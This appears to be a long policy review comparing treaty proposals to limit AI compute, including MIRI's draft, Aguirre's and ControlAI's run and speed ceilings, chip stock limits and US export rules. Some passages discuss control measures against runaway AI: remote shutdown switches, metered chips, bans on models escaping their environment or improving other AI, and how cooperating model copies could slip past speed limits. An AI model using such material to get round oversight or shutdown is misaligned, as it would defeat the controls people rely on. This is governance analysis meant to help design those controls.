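### Why limits on computing need limits on research

Scher and colleagues argue that compute limits would fail without restrictions on research, because algorithms keep improving. They use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that pace, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

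Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. The agency would have time to lower its limits if progress were steady, but a discovery of that size might come without warning. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI that need far less computing than current methods. Counting chips would offer little protection against such approaches.

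The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods of training across many sites that would allow development outside monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The agency would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision.

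A list of approved techniques ties the research restrictions to the training rules. Developers could use only listed methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check the code. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This would make secret discoveries hard to use at scale in a declared facility, but would not stop anyone from using them on an unmonitored cluster.

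Verifying the research ban would depend more on monitoring people than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview them, track their employment and protect whistleblowers, which might expose a large secret programme. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and nothing in the draft would reliably find such a group. This is a serious weakness because every numerical limit in the agreement depends on algorithms not improving much.

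### Is 16 chips too low?

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader argued that a limit of 16 chips was too strict. The reader took the largest current training runs to be 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match one. Because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match one even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

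One of the drafters replied that the disagreement was mostly about the run ceiling. The reader wanted to keep people from matching the largest existing models, while the draft forbids runs 500 times smaller. Sixty-four chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of two years. The drafter also pointed out that the reader's 50-year test was calculated with 16-bit numbers, and that it gives 32 chips with the faster 8-bit ones.

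This answers the objection only for someone who already accepts the 10^24 FLOP ceiling. If dangerous abilities first appear around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 64 chips would be safe for decades, and the stricter limit would inconvenience university laboratories without any benefit. If they appear just above 10^24, six months is uncomfortably short.

MIRI says that nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict fairly well how more computing improves a model's ability to predict text if algorithms and data stay the same, but they can't convert that into a forecast of dangerous abilities. MIRI calls its choice of ceiling "a gamble" and prefers to set it low.

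A limit of 16 chips may also be too low to enforce, since MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of that size. A higher limit would not solve this, because it would let people legally keep larger clusters undeclared without making the smaller ones any easier to find. The two-year figure applies only to someone who obeys the cluster rule, and someone who hid 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days.

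### The existing chips and breakout time

The draft leaves existing chips in use and allows factories to make more. Its critics could reasonably object that a government that decided to break the agreement would already have the chips and factories it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and closing the factories might extend breakout time to a decade or more, because a government would first have to rebuild the industry.

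They reply that people would lose the benefits of current AI services if governments destroyed the chips, and that monitored facilities would at least make a violation easy to see and stop. Inspectors would be on site, and other governments would know where the chips were and could disable them. The draft permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. Its optional cap on chip production could also prevent stockpiling. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

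These measures might deter a government that feared the response, but they would not slow down one prepared to face it. At the computing rate the authors use, a declared facility with 100,000 H100s could pass the run ceiling in under three hours and match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. In the five days the draft allows a government to explain suspicious activity, the same facility could perform 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 43 times the ceiling. Other governments could act sooner in an emergency, but they would have to decide within days whether to resort to sabotage or bombing.

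Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either option would make the response faster and less violent than an air strike, but would need hardware that rivals trusted. Each government would also have to accept that the other could turn off a large part of its economy.

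### A ceiling below models that already exist

As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, according to Scher and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, used about four times that amount. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford. The draft would therefore ban new training runs smaller than those behind models that millions of people already use and that MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense.

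MIRI argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP after the agreement took effect would be better than one trained with the same amount today, because algorithms would have improved in the meantime. It expected governments to take one or two years to adopt the agreement. Setting the limit below the compute used to train the strongest current models leaves room for that improvement and for any illicit research that follows. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and it would accept models somewhat better than today's if anyone could show at what point models become dangerous.

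Scher and colleagues also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. The treaty is a good precedent for a numerical cap on a single event, but it did not limit the number of tests, just as the run ceiling does not limit the number of training runs.

The harder problem is that a ceiling on new training does not limit the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues assume in their draft that people can safely keep running these models on any number of chips in monitored facilities. They based this on the models of August 2025, which did not "obviously seem capable enough" to make substantial progress towards superintelligence through inference alone. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and an agreement adopted now would leave those in use too. If any of them could do substantial AI research,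 the same reasoning would require governments to control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues warn that checking how people use such models could become much more expensive or impossible.

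## The case for pairing a run ceiling with a speed ceiling

The MIRI draft lets people run existing models on any number of monitored chips. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would also limit how fast models run. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes ceilings of 10^27 FLOP on the computing behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system produces outputs. He argues that the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute to run as well as to train, so limits on both could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

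*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, also pairs a run ceiling with a speed ceiling. Its first phase is meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of treaty proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), lists the plan's ceilings as 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre endorses the plan but expects it to need more political will than his own, because it would channel all frontier AI development through one international body.

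Both run ceilings are a thousand times higher than MIRI's. When Aguirre wrote, no training run had reached his ceiling, so it would have left every existing model legal.

### What each speed ceiling applies to

| | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Run ceiling | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed ceiling | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Monitoring threshold for runs | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
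| Monitoring threshold for speed | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Run ceiling divided by speed ceiling | 116 days | 3.2 years |

Aguirre's speed ceiling applies to a running system. The essay's *Appendixes* define the speed as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model that answers steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, so the ceiling would let one system use about 100,000 of them. At the slower standard rate, it could use 250,000.

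It is less clear what the speed ceiling in *A Narrow Path* covers. Koopmanschap and Barten's table does not specify whether the 10^19 FLOP/s limit applies to a building, a company or a running system. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, requires a licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. That threshold applies to the capacity of a facility or provider, so the ceiling probably does too, though the brief mentions neither of the plan's ceilings.

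If the ceiling applies to facilities, it is strict. Aguirre equates 10^19 FLOP/s with 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were larger than that, although many of them do other work. A ceiling on each cloud provider would be even stricter, because a company with twenty sites would have to divide 10,000 chips among them.

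A limit in FLOP/s also needs a rule about number formats. Aguirre treats 1,000 H100s as equal to 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which implies that a B200 is ten times as fast. That is roughly true if the B200 uses 4-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers it is only a little over twice as fast. His ceiling could therefore allow about 10,000 B200s or more than 40,000, depending on the format. He leaves such details to a standards organisation.

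### What counts towards Aguirre's total

Aguirre's accounting would close some of the gaps that a simple run ceiling leaves. Fine-tuning adds to the total of the model it starts from, so a developer could not get a fresh allowance by splitting a long training process into several runs. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the small model's total includes the larger one's training.

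A ceiling on a run's total compute also has gaps. A developer who trains several models and discards the weaker ones after human review would count only the compute for the model it keeps. For example, it could use 10^28 FLOP across ten runs of 10^27 FLOP each and keep one legal model.

In the main chapter, the ceiling also counts the computing a model does while in use, if that work contributes to the output. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then works on one long project, with each step building on the last. That leaves 10^26 FLOP for the project, which the system would use up in 11.6 days at the maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s.

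Human intervention could extend the project, because the count includes the work behind earlier AI outputs only back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. If an employee substantially rewrote the system's interim report on day 11, the work behind that report would no longer count. Inspectors would have to judge whether the employee had significantly changed the report or just reworded it.

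The example regulations in the appendixes are weaker because they apply the 10^27 limit only to training, so the same system could work at full speed indefinitely. The broader rule protects better against systems that work for weeks without supervision, but it requires a record of which computations influenced each output, which is much more record-keeping than a training total requires.

### The minimum time for a training run

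If a speed ceiling covers training, dividing the run ceiling by it gives the shortest time in which anyone could reach the run ceiling:

**minimum time = run ceiling ÷ speed ceiling**

Under the limits in *A Narrow Path*, a developer training at the maximum speed of 10^19 FLOP per second would take 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach the run ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. In 100 days, the developer would reach only 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Few developers would keep one run going for three years, so the speed ceiling would limit most training and the run ceiling would rarely matter.

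That delay could also give inspectors time to respond to a violation. If a facility has only enough chips for 10^19 FLOP/s, its owner cannot finish a run of 10^27 FLOP sooner just by deciding to ignore the agreement. The owner would first have to bring in more chips or connect the facility to others. If software set the speed limit on a much larger cluster, disabling that software would remove the delay.

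The same division for Aguirre's limits gives 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. This is not a minimum training time, because his speed ceiling covers only inference. A developer with a million H100s could train at 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, four times the speed ceiling, and reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Reinforcement learning is a borderline case because the model produces outputs throughout training, and Aguirre's definitions don't settle whether the speed ceiling would apply to generating them.

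Dividing a run-size threshold by a speed threshold shows how quickly a data centre that stays under the speed threshold could reach that run size. A data centre just below ControlAI's 10^17 FLOP/s threshold would need 3.2 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the size at which a training run needs a licence. Under Aguirre's thresholds, a cluster just small enough to avoid the stricter checks could reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. That gap makes medium-sized models harder to track, but it hardly affects enforcement of the 10^27 FLOP ceiling, which the same cluster would need about 32 years to reach.

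### Many copies of one model

A ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s would not affect an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model that uses a trillion weights could therefore produce up to 50 million tokens a second under Aguirre's ceiling. That is enough for a million copies to write 50 tokens a second each, faster than people read.

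The effect of the speed ceiling depends on when copies of a model count as one system. Under Aguirre's definitions, a computation counts towards an output if changing its result could have changed that output. Copies that serve unrelated customers would therefore count separately, and a company could run any number of them, but a million copies that divide up a research project and read one another's results would count together.

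A company with a million H100s could run ten separate systems, each at the speed ceiling by Aguirre's conversion. If those systems began exchanging findings, they would become a single system running at ten times the permitted speed. The company could do this without moving any chips or starting a new training run, and an inspector who counted chips would see no difference.

Limits on the connections between chips would not reliably prevent it either. Aguirre suggests that each chip should connect only to other chips on an approved list. This works as a limit on training large models because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. But copies of a finished model can cooperate by sending short text messages, which need very little bandwidth and look much like the data centre's normal traffic.

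A ceiling on each facility would count every copy running there, including unrelated copies that serve customers, so no one would have to determine which copies are communicating with each other. But it would restrict ordinary commercial use, and a company could still run cooperating copies in several facilities. Only a ceiling on a country's total chip stock would limit how many copies it can run altogether.

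### Licences, metered chips and liability

Aguirre would rely heavily on the chips themselves for enforcement. A metered chip would perform a licensed amount of computing and then stop until a remote "governor" renewed its permission. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but a chip could also require signatures from several parties. If each licence covered 10^25 FLOP, a training run at the ceiling would need 100 licences, and a governor could halt the run by refusing the next one.

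Aguirre's example plan begins with the United States asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and high-speed clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a governor. Koopmanschap and Barten classify both thresholds as licensing, but Aguirre asks only that developers register the runs. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the ceilings if algorithms improved or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

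Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, since phones and some data-centre processors use similar security features. This is much more optimistic than the expert views the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported, which included the view that it is totally impossible. A phone maker can lock a stolen phone because the thief has few resources, but a treaty would need chips that could resist a government with its own engineers and physical control of the hardware.

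Older chips are another weakness. Aguirre expects firmware updates could add many of the controls to them, but accepts that lasting security would require new generations of hardware. An owner who wanted to cheat could refuse the updates. For Aguirre's proposal, Koopmanschap and Barten list no measures to find hidden facilities, whereas *A Narrow Path* includes satellite and aerial surveillance and monitoring of electricity use.

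Aguirre does not expect the ceilings to prevent every dangerous system. Unless the ceilings were very low, developers might stay within them and still build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. He would therefore make everyone responsible for such a system liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault, and hold executives personally liable for gross negligence.

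Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. They could also avoid it by staying well below the compute ceilings, at no more than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for inference. This would give companies a commercial reason to build smaller systems and keep good records. It would do little to restrain a government's secret project, which nobody could easily sue.

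ControlAI relies more on a national regulator with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centres above the speed threshold would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would have to declare their purpose and seek approval for changes that made the model more capable.

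The regulator could also prohibit certain behaviour in models below the compute thresholds, such as escaping their intended environment or improving other AI systems. These prohibitions would address dangers that compute limits miss, but inspectors would have to determine what a model could do rather than count its chips or operations.

### Criticism of the plans

Aguirre himself makes one of the strongest criticisms of compute ceilings. He cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that a ceiling would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI systems improved at that pace. Faster hardware would also bring ever smaller clusters, and eventually single chips, above the monitoring thresholds.

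A reader made a similar objection in the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, arguing that governments could not easily stop algorithmic progress by monitoring large data centres. The plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would partly address this by slowing one source of progress, but researchers could still find better algorithms themselves.

The pseudonymous blogger starship006 (2024) called the plan's safety conditions fairly costly and said the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. A commenter in the discussion argued that the ban on AI improving AI would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to help.

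One of the drafters replied that the ban covered only "found systems", meaning AI that developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. The drafter thought this exempted most software and made the ban much less burdensome. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems fit the definition, because training finds their weights by optimisation. This seems right, so the exemption would protect conventional software but would not help a company that wanted to use a language model to write training code for its next model.

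Another reader worried about who would operate the plan's emergency shutdown. A cloud provider might hesitate to shut down a model if doing so lost it money, so the reader suggested giving the regulator that power and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator acted needlessly. The reader later concluded that the plan's proposed hardware controls were probably meant to give the regulator this power, with providers handling shutdowns until the controls existed. Until then, enforcement would depend on providers acting quickly against their own interests.

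## The case for limiting the chip stock itself

The ceilings in Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path* apply to training runs and computing speed, so a country could keep buying chips and building more data centres. Supporters of a stock ceiling would limit the chips themselves. Training, experiments, synthetic data and inference all use much the same hardware, so a country that has reached its limit can do more of one only by doing less of another.

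Suppose a country is limited to 100,000 H100s, which can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Its developers use 3 × 10^26 for one large training run, 2 × 10^26 for thousands of small experiments and 3 × 10^26 for generating synthetic data. That leaves less than 5 × 10^26 for running models for users. A run ceiling would apply only to the large run and perhaps the synthetic data, but the stock ceiling limits all four uses, along with any others negotiators did not foresee.

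### Production caps and chip registries

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. The plan would cap chip production, restrict exports and keep a global registry of how many AI chips each factory makes and who buys them. Separate records would track each chip after its sale. Cloud companies would also have to verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

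These controls support a limit on training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but do not commit to that number. They also want to control the supply of chips because run limits are easy to evade. A developer could split a large run into pieces small enough to satisfy a limit built into each chip. They doubt that restricting the connections between chips will work for long, and would use such restrictions only alongside measures that track or limit total computing.

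A production cap limits the world's stock only gradually. In the long run, the stock equals annual output times the number of years owners keep each chip. If factories are allowed to make a million H100-equivalents a year and owners scrap them after five years, the stock settles at five million. If owners start keeping chips for seven years, it settles at seven million, even though no factory has exceeded the cap. A production cap also doesn't determine which countries get the new chips. A ceiling on each country's holdings does, but every country then has to prove how many chips it has.

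### Why new chips are easier to count than training runs

A training run leaves little physical trace, whereas new chips pass through a small group of companies before anyone can use them. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market above 80 per cent. If an inspector had TSMC's production records and Nvidia's sales records, a large discrepancy between them would suggest that chips had gone missing.

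Al Ramiah and colleagues would also monitor the specialised equipment and components that chip factories need, to make a secret factory harder to build. The United States already regulates some of these steps. A rule issued in November 2026 requires chip factories and packaging companies to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed the chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

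But supply records miss chips that left the factory before the registry began, and they do not always show the real buyer. US officials cite credible public reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. China also makes its own AI chips, so a worldwide count would be reliable only if China opened its factories to inspectors.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule limited

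The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the closest any government has come to a system of national chip ceilings. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could obtain advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. Most countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle group with limited allocations. The table combines the bureau's text with figures from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

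| Part of the rule | Limit | Substitution it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 49,901 H100-equivalents for each middle-group country through 2027 | Getting restricted chips to China through other countries |
| Company shares | Approved US companies had to keep at least 50% of their AI computing in the United States and 75% in the United States and allied countries, with no more than 7% in any one middle-group country | Moving the largest clusters abroad under an American owner |
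| Model weights | A licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Importing a finished model instead of the chips to train one |
| Rented training | Companies using the exemption for allies could not rent outsiders enough computing to train such a model | Renting chips instead of buying them |

The bureau set the allocations in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the bits doubles its speed.

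This largely solves the number-format problem in Aguirre's speed ceiling. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 22,000 B200s. But TPP ignores memory, which matters a lot for inference.

### How firm were the limits?

The country allocation was much looser than a national stock ceiling. Small buyers could each obtain up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and CSIS notes that these did not count towards the allocation of 49,901. Thirty companies using the full exemption would have added 50,970, more than the whole allocation.

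Approved companies also had separate allowances, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips would not count against the host country's allocation. By the end of 2027, an approved company from a middle-group country could have held about 320,000 H100-equivalents. Two such companies in one country could have raised its total to about 690,000. The allocation therefore mainly limited buyers that had not met the bureau's security requirements.

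The caps on what share of a company's chips could go to certain countries did not limit how many chips it could own. An American company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, and it could have raised that to 140,000 by buying another million and putting most of them in the United States.

According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep middle-group countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 FLOP. The allocation alone could not have done this, because 49,901 H100s in one cluster would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days at the standard rate. A buyer with 1,699 H100s would need 4.7 years, so the small-buyer exemption didn't undermine this aim as long as buyers didn't pool their chips.

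The threshold for weights applied to finished models, which a thief could copy anywhere at once. It exempted published weights and many models built on them, and the rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, a developer needed a licence for a model built on published weights only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that open model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a developer could have added 4 × 10^25 and exported the result without a licence, while a closed model trained from scratch with 10^26 operations would have needed one.

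### What critics said, and why nobody could test the rule

CSIS warned that middle-group countries would resent being kept behind and might build AI industries less dependent on the United States. Poland and the Baltic states, for example, supported American security policy but were not on the list of allies. The exemption for published weights also gave excluded countries a reason to adopt open models, many of them Chinese. DeepSeek released its open R1 model a week after the bureau announced the rule, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how this shook American confidence that the spread of AI could be controlled.

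Companies objected to the administrative burden. Oracle complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that export controls had previously targeted a list of restricted countries, but the new rule required licences everywhere. Oracle sells cloud computing and had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, so it had an interest in defeating the rule, but the change it described was real. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called the rule a "global rationing system" in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) and expected importers to race one another for each country's allocation. A treaty with national ceilings would create the same race unless each government decided in advance how to divide its allowance.

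In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Most of its requirements would have applied from 15 May, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce them. The formal rescission came only in November 2026. The rule therefore shows that a government can write national chip limits in a common unit and connect them to a training threshold, but not whether buyers would have obeyed the limits or how much smuggling they would have prevented.

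### Selling H200s to China by ratio

The Trump administration took a different approach in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026 the bureau has been willing to consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Previously, it would have been expected to refuse such applications. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the seller must show that the exports won't delay orders from American customers.

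The rule also caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, Chinese buyers may receive up to 50,000. That is about as much TPP as India's basic allocation under the Diffusion Rule would have allowed over three years.

This ratio limits China to a third of the two countries' combined purchases of any one product, but not to a third of their combined computing power. American companies can buy newer chips that China cannot. The limit rises whenever Americans buy more H200s, and it doesn't count chips that China already has or makes itself. The bureau says the conditions are meant to keep a destination from having more computing capability than the United States, which is a much weaker aim than limiting how much computing either country has.

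### Who does a rented chip count against?

A ratio on exports also leaves Chinese companies free to rent chips in other countries. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At about a kilowatt per chip, that could power some 600,000 H100s, twelve times Malaysia's basic allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

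The November 2026 rule restricts this kind of renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to a company based in China or another restricted country. Data centres that share work count together, and chips already installed can need authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer.

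The Diffusion Rule depended mainly on who owned the chips and where they were, but the new rule depends on who uses them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the new rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

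Suppose an American company owns 20,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese developer. Counting the chips against the United States or Malaysia would be easier, because inspectors can check ownership records and visit the building, but it would let China exceed its ceiling. Counting them against China would prevent this but would require reliable customer records, and each country's total could change every hour.

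Short rentals would also cause a problem if a treaty counted average use over a year. A country could rent 120,000 H100s for one month and have them count as only 10,000. In 30 days, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for a very large training run. Negotiators would instead have to limit the number of chips a country uses at any one time.

Companies may also be able to avoid the November rule by renting chips at several sites. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres would have 14,000 in total but would apparently remain below the threshold at every site. That arrangement would still suit inference, which needs little communication between sites.

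One solution would be to count every rented chip against both the country that owns it and the country that uses it. Neither country could then exceed its ceiling through renting, and each would have a reason to report chips the other might hide. But a rented chip would use up twice as much of the world's allowance as one its owner used, which would discourage an ordinary and mostly harmless business.

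### Harmless uses and faster chips

A stock ceiling restricts a hospital that analyses scans as much as a company training a dangerous model, because both need chips. Governments could exempt some uses. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* describes such an exemption in the November rule, for systems that only recommend products or content. The exemption does not cover systems that can generate new content.

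Exemptions like this make a ceiling less burdensome, but they also reduce its main advantage, which is that inspectors only have to count chips and do not need to know what the chips are doing. Once some uses are exempt, inspectors must check that nobody has switched an exempt cluster to training.

A limit on the number of chips would also let a country gain computing power by replacing old chips with better ones. CSIS cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a country limited to 50,000 chips could quadruple its computing power in 3.8 years by replacing them all. A ceiling in TPP or H100-equivalents would prevent this, because the country would have to scrap more than one old chip for each new one it installed.

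The Diffusion Rule's allocation would cover either 50,000 H100s or 13,193 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP). CSIS describes this as a shrinking allocation, which is misleading. The allocation would shrink only relative to countries that could keep expanding. Under a treaty that limited everyone, better chips would mainly reduce electricity use and free up space in data centres.

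Owners would need to keep old chips running while they installed and tested new ones. A treaty could let them exceed the ceiling briefly during each replacement, but inspectors would have to make sure the old chips were removed. Otherwise a country could use a series of replacements to keep an illegal surplus.

### Equal or proportional ceilings

The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's most advanced AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, according to MUFG. These are rounded estimates from a bank's chart, but they are good enough to show why negotiators would disagree about where to set the ceilings. If the world total is 100 units, the main options are:

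| Ceilings | United States | China | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both countries | 75 | 15 | Neither can expand |
| Halve both stocks | 37.5 | 7.5 | Both make the same percentage cut |
| Equal ceilings at China's level | 15 | 15 | The United States gives up 80% of its stock |
| Equal ceilings halfway between | 45 | 45 | The United States gives up 40%; China can triple its stock |
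| Equal ceilings at the US level | 75 | 75 | China can expand fivefold |

Proportional ceilings would preserve America's five-to-one advantage. Equal ceilings would either require large American cuts or allow a large Chinese expansion, and such an expansion would defeat much of the purpose of a treaty meant to slow AI development.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. If they are right about China, a permanent freeze at current levels would fail no matter how well inspectors could verify it.

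Arms control offers precedents for both unequal limits, as in SALT I and the London Naval Treaty, and equal ones, as in SALT II and START I. But the two superpowers had launcher forces of broadly similar size, so equal limits did not require either to give up most of its arsenal.

Negotiators could start with unequal ceilings and gradually narrow the gap. For example, the United States could stay at 75 units while China's ceiling rose from 15 to 45 over ten years. China would still be behind, though by much less, and the United States would have to accept a tripling of its rival's capacity. Ceilings on training runs avoid this dispute because both countries can accept the same limit without giving up any chips.

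American export controls give Washington some leverage over China, but a threat to tighten them can produce an agreement only if the United States would ease them in return. China would gain very little from accepting a lower ceiling if it still could not buy the chips to reach it.

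## The case against relying on compute ceilings

The proposals described so far assume that limiting chips or operations also limits what AI systems can do. Sceptics think this link is too weak to base a treaty on. Better algorithms let developers achieve more under the same ceiling, and two models trained with equal amounts of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Some would rather set limits on the capabilities that models show in tests.

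### How fast better algorithms loosen a ceiling

MIRI estimates that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year, a figure it takes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, its amount of training data and how well it predicted standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

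Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then had to separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better methods. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training method. On average, multiplying compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) raised a model's score by 0.168 points. Better methods raised the scores of leading models by 0.297 points a year, which gives:

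**yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold**

This result depends heavily on just 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 gives about a twentyfold fall. The estimates range from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI researcher studied the narrower question of how quickly developers can match an existing model's ability with less compute. The researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests and tracked the smallest training run that had reached each score. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and about 60-fold by a weighted average. As a check, the researcher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came seven and a half months later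 and beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute.

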